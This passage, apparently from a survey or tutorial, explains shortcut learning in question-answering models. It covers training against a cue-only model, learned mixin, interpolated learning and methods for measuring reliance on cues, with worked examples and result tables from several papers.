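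RoBERTa-base is a small model from 2019, so we can't assume its result holds for models that now score about 90% on BoolQ. Newer models may also answer from memory, because the published BoolQ examples change the question but keep the passage. For example, a model may not need the passage to answer that George Washington never lived in the White House. Editing the passage avoids this, as when the researchers swapped the dates of historical events in DROP. Even then, a high score wouldn't prove that a model reads properly, because a contrast set covers only a few of the possible edits.

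### Training against a cue-only model

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) keep all the training examples but change what a model learns from them. They first train a simple model on the cue alone. For visual questions, its input is the type of question, such as "what color". For SQuAD, its input is how well the words of each sentence match those of the question.

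They then train the main model together with the cue-only model, whose weights no longer change. If p(y) is the main model's probability for the answer y and b(y) is the cue-only model's, the combined probability is

p̂(y) = p(y) · b(y) / Σ p(y′) · b(y′)

where the sum covers all possible answers y′. If the main model gives "no" 0.6 and the cue-only model gives it 0.2, the combined probability of "no" is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27. Training adjusts the main model to make p̂ high for the correct answer. At test time, the researchers discard the cue-only model and use p alone.

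For example, suppose that 80 of 100 questions beginning with "did" have the answer "yes", and the cue-only model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. If the main model starts at 0.5 for both answers, p̂ is 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". With the usual loss, each example pushes the model towards its correct answer with a strength of 1 − p̂. The 80 "yes" questions push with a strength of 0.2 each and the 20 "no" questions with 0.8 each, so the total is 16 in both directions and the main model learns no preference from the word "did". In ordinary training, every question would push with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 40 towards "yes" and 10 towards "no", so the model would learn to prefer "yes".

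The formula assumes that the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the answer. When they aren't, the main model can overcorrect. The researchers tested this by adding two markers to MNLI's hypotheses: a digit that usually revealed the label, and a second marker that showed when the digit was random. In the random cases, the main model gave the label indicated by the digit an average probability of only 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give it about 33%. The main model had learned to favour the other labels to cancel the cue-only model's expected mistakes.

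Their second version, the learned mixin, raises b(y) to a power g(x) that the main model learns for each input x. When g is zero, the cue-only model has no influence. The learned mixin brought the average probability to 34.5%. But the main model can set g to zero everywhere and go back to learning the cue, so a third version adds a penalty to prevent that.

The method raised scores by 12 points on VQA-CP v2, 9 on SQuAD with added misleading sentences and 6 on a version of TriviaQA that tests on entity types missing from training. These gains depend on knowing the cue in advance. On VQA-CP, the cue-only model uses the question types whose common answers the test set changes. The researchers also used the test sets to choose the strength of the penalty, so the results for the method's third version are probably somewhat too high.

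A model can use several shortcuts to answer the same SQuAD question, so discouraging one may leave the others. In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) weight each training example by several cues at once and by how strong each cue is in the training data. They report that using several cues and accounting for their strength both improved scores, on the training dataset and on others. Their method needs no extra data or larger model.

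More recent results from outside question answering suggest that the benefit can be narrow. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) compared methods of training BERT on three datasets of text pairs. The table gives average accuracy on the ordinary development sets, on tests such as HANS where a known shortcut fails, and on a broader collection of difficult examples.

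| Training | Ordinary | Shortcut fails | Broader stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8% | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| Combined with a cue-only model | 86.5% | 61.0% | 63.1% |
| Interpolated learning | 87.4% | 67.1% | 68.9% |

Combining the model with a cue-only model greatly improved results where the known shortcut fails, but didn't improve them on the broader tests. Interpolated learning, which the same study proposed, improved results on both. This method finds examples that a small model gets wrong and mixes their internal representations into those of easier examples with the same label.

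A model that succeeds on such tests can still encode the cue. Joshi and colleagues predicted from RoBERTa's internal representation whether two sentences had high word overlap, with 90.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 91.3% after training with a cue-only model. When they removed the information about overlap from the representation, the model's accuracy on difficult pairs fell sharply. A model needs information about which words two sentences share, so debiasing should aim to stop it from relying on that information alone.

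### How much reliance remains

Higher scores on a difficult test are only indirect evidence that a model relies less on a cue. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) measured models' reliance on seven features in SQuAD. These include the number of words between the answer and the nearest question word, the position of the answer, and the number of names in the passage that match the question word, a feature close to type matching.

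For each feature, they split SQuAD's validation questions into two groups at the threshold that gave the largest difference in a model's exact-match score. For the distance between the answer and the nearest question word, that threshold was seven words, and the group on which the model did worse contained 1,651 of the 10,570 questions.

To allow for chance, they drew 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group. They then subtracted a high estimate for the worse group (the 97.5th percentile) from a low estimate for the better group (the 2.5th percentile). For example, if the groups score 85% and 75%, the estimates might be 82.5% and 78%, and the measured gap would be 4.5 points. A gap can also arise because one group's questions are harder for everyone, so they calculated the same gaps for SQuAD's human annotators and found a considerable one only for answer length.

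They then applied three training methods to BERT, one feature at a time. The first repeats examples from the rarer group until both groups are equally common. The second is the learned mixin with its penalty. The third, confidence regularisation, trains the model to be less confident on examples that a cue-only model can solve. The table also gives the change in F1 on AdversarialQA (questions written to fool a model), Natural Questions and TriviaQA, averaged over six features.

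| Method | Effect on the gaps | Change in F1, all three datasets | Change in F1, Natural Questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating rarer examples | Smaller for every feature | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Learned mixin | Largest average reduction, but inconsistent | −5.3 | −13.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | Inconsistent, sometimes larger | +2.3 | +5.9 |

The simplest method was the only one that reduced the gap for every feature. The learned mixin reduced the gaps most on average, but it often lowered accuracy on SQuAD, and a gap can shrink just because the model gets worse at the easier group. Scores on another dataset can also improve without the model relying less on the cue. When Mikula and colleagues applied confidence regularisation to the distance between answer and question words, F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points although the gap grew by 1.1 points.

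Reducing one gap tended to widen others. When each method worked best on its own target, the remaining gaps grew by 0.31 to 0.6 points on average. This supports treating several cues together. But the comparison may be unfair to the learned mixin and confidence regularisation, because the researchers tuned both on one feature and used the same settings for the rest. They also built the cue-only models differently from the original papers and ran each experiment once.

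### Why another dataset may not reveal a shortcut

Researchers often test whether a model has learned more than the quirks of its training data by evaluating it on another dataset for the same task. If the cue also works there, the test can favour the model that relies on it. Suppose model A answers 95% of questions correctly when the cue works and 40% when it fails, while model B answers 85% and 75% correctly. On a dataset where the cue works for 90% of questions, A scores 89.5% and B scores 84%. Where it works for half, A scores 67.5% and B scores 80%. A scores higher on any dataset where the cue works for more than about 78% of questions, however different that dataset is in other ways.

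Mikula and colleagues found that question-answering datasets share cues. They trained RoBERTa-large on other datasets and measured its gaps on SQuAD's questions. Every gap they had found after training on SQuAD also appeared after training on at least one of the other datasets. Training on TriviaQA made all of the gaps larger, and only training on AdversarialQA reduced all of those that exceeded the human level.

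Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, asked whether scores on other datasets at least put models in the right order. They ranked ten models trained on SQuAD by their score on each dataset and by how much accuracy they lost on SQuAD questions where one of five shortcuts fails. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The table's last column shows RoBERTa-large's average accuracy loss when the shortcuts failed, after training on the dataset in that row.

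| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance (τ) | Accuracy lost after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Scores on Natural Questions and SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, predicted almost nothing about which models relied least on shortcuts, and ordinary SQuAD scores were a better predictor. T5-Large, for example, had the highest score on Natural Questions but lost 4.7% of its accuracy when the shortcuts failed, compared with 3.6% for the model that lost the least. This also weakens the case for confidence regularisation, since most of its gain in Mikula and colleagues' experiment came from Natural Questions.

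General ability may explain why TriviaQA ranks models so well even though training on it makes a model rely heavily on shortcuts. Stronger models tend to do better on both TriviaQA and SQuAD's harder questions, so the two rankings can agree even if TriviaQA doesn't expose any particular shortcut. With only ten models, the differences between the four highest correlations could also be due to chance.
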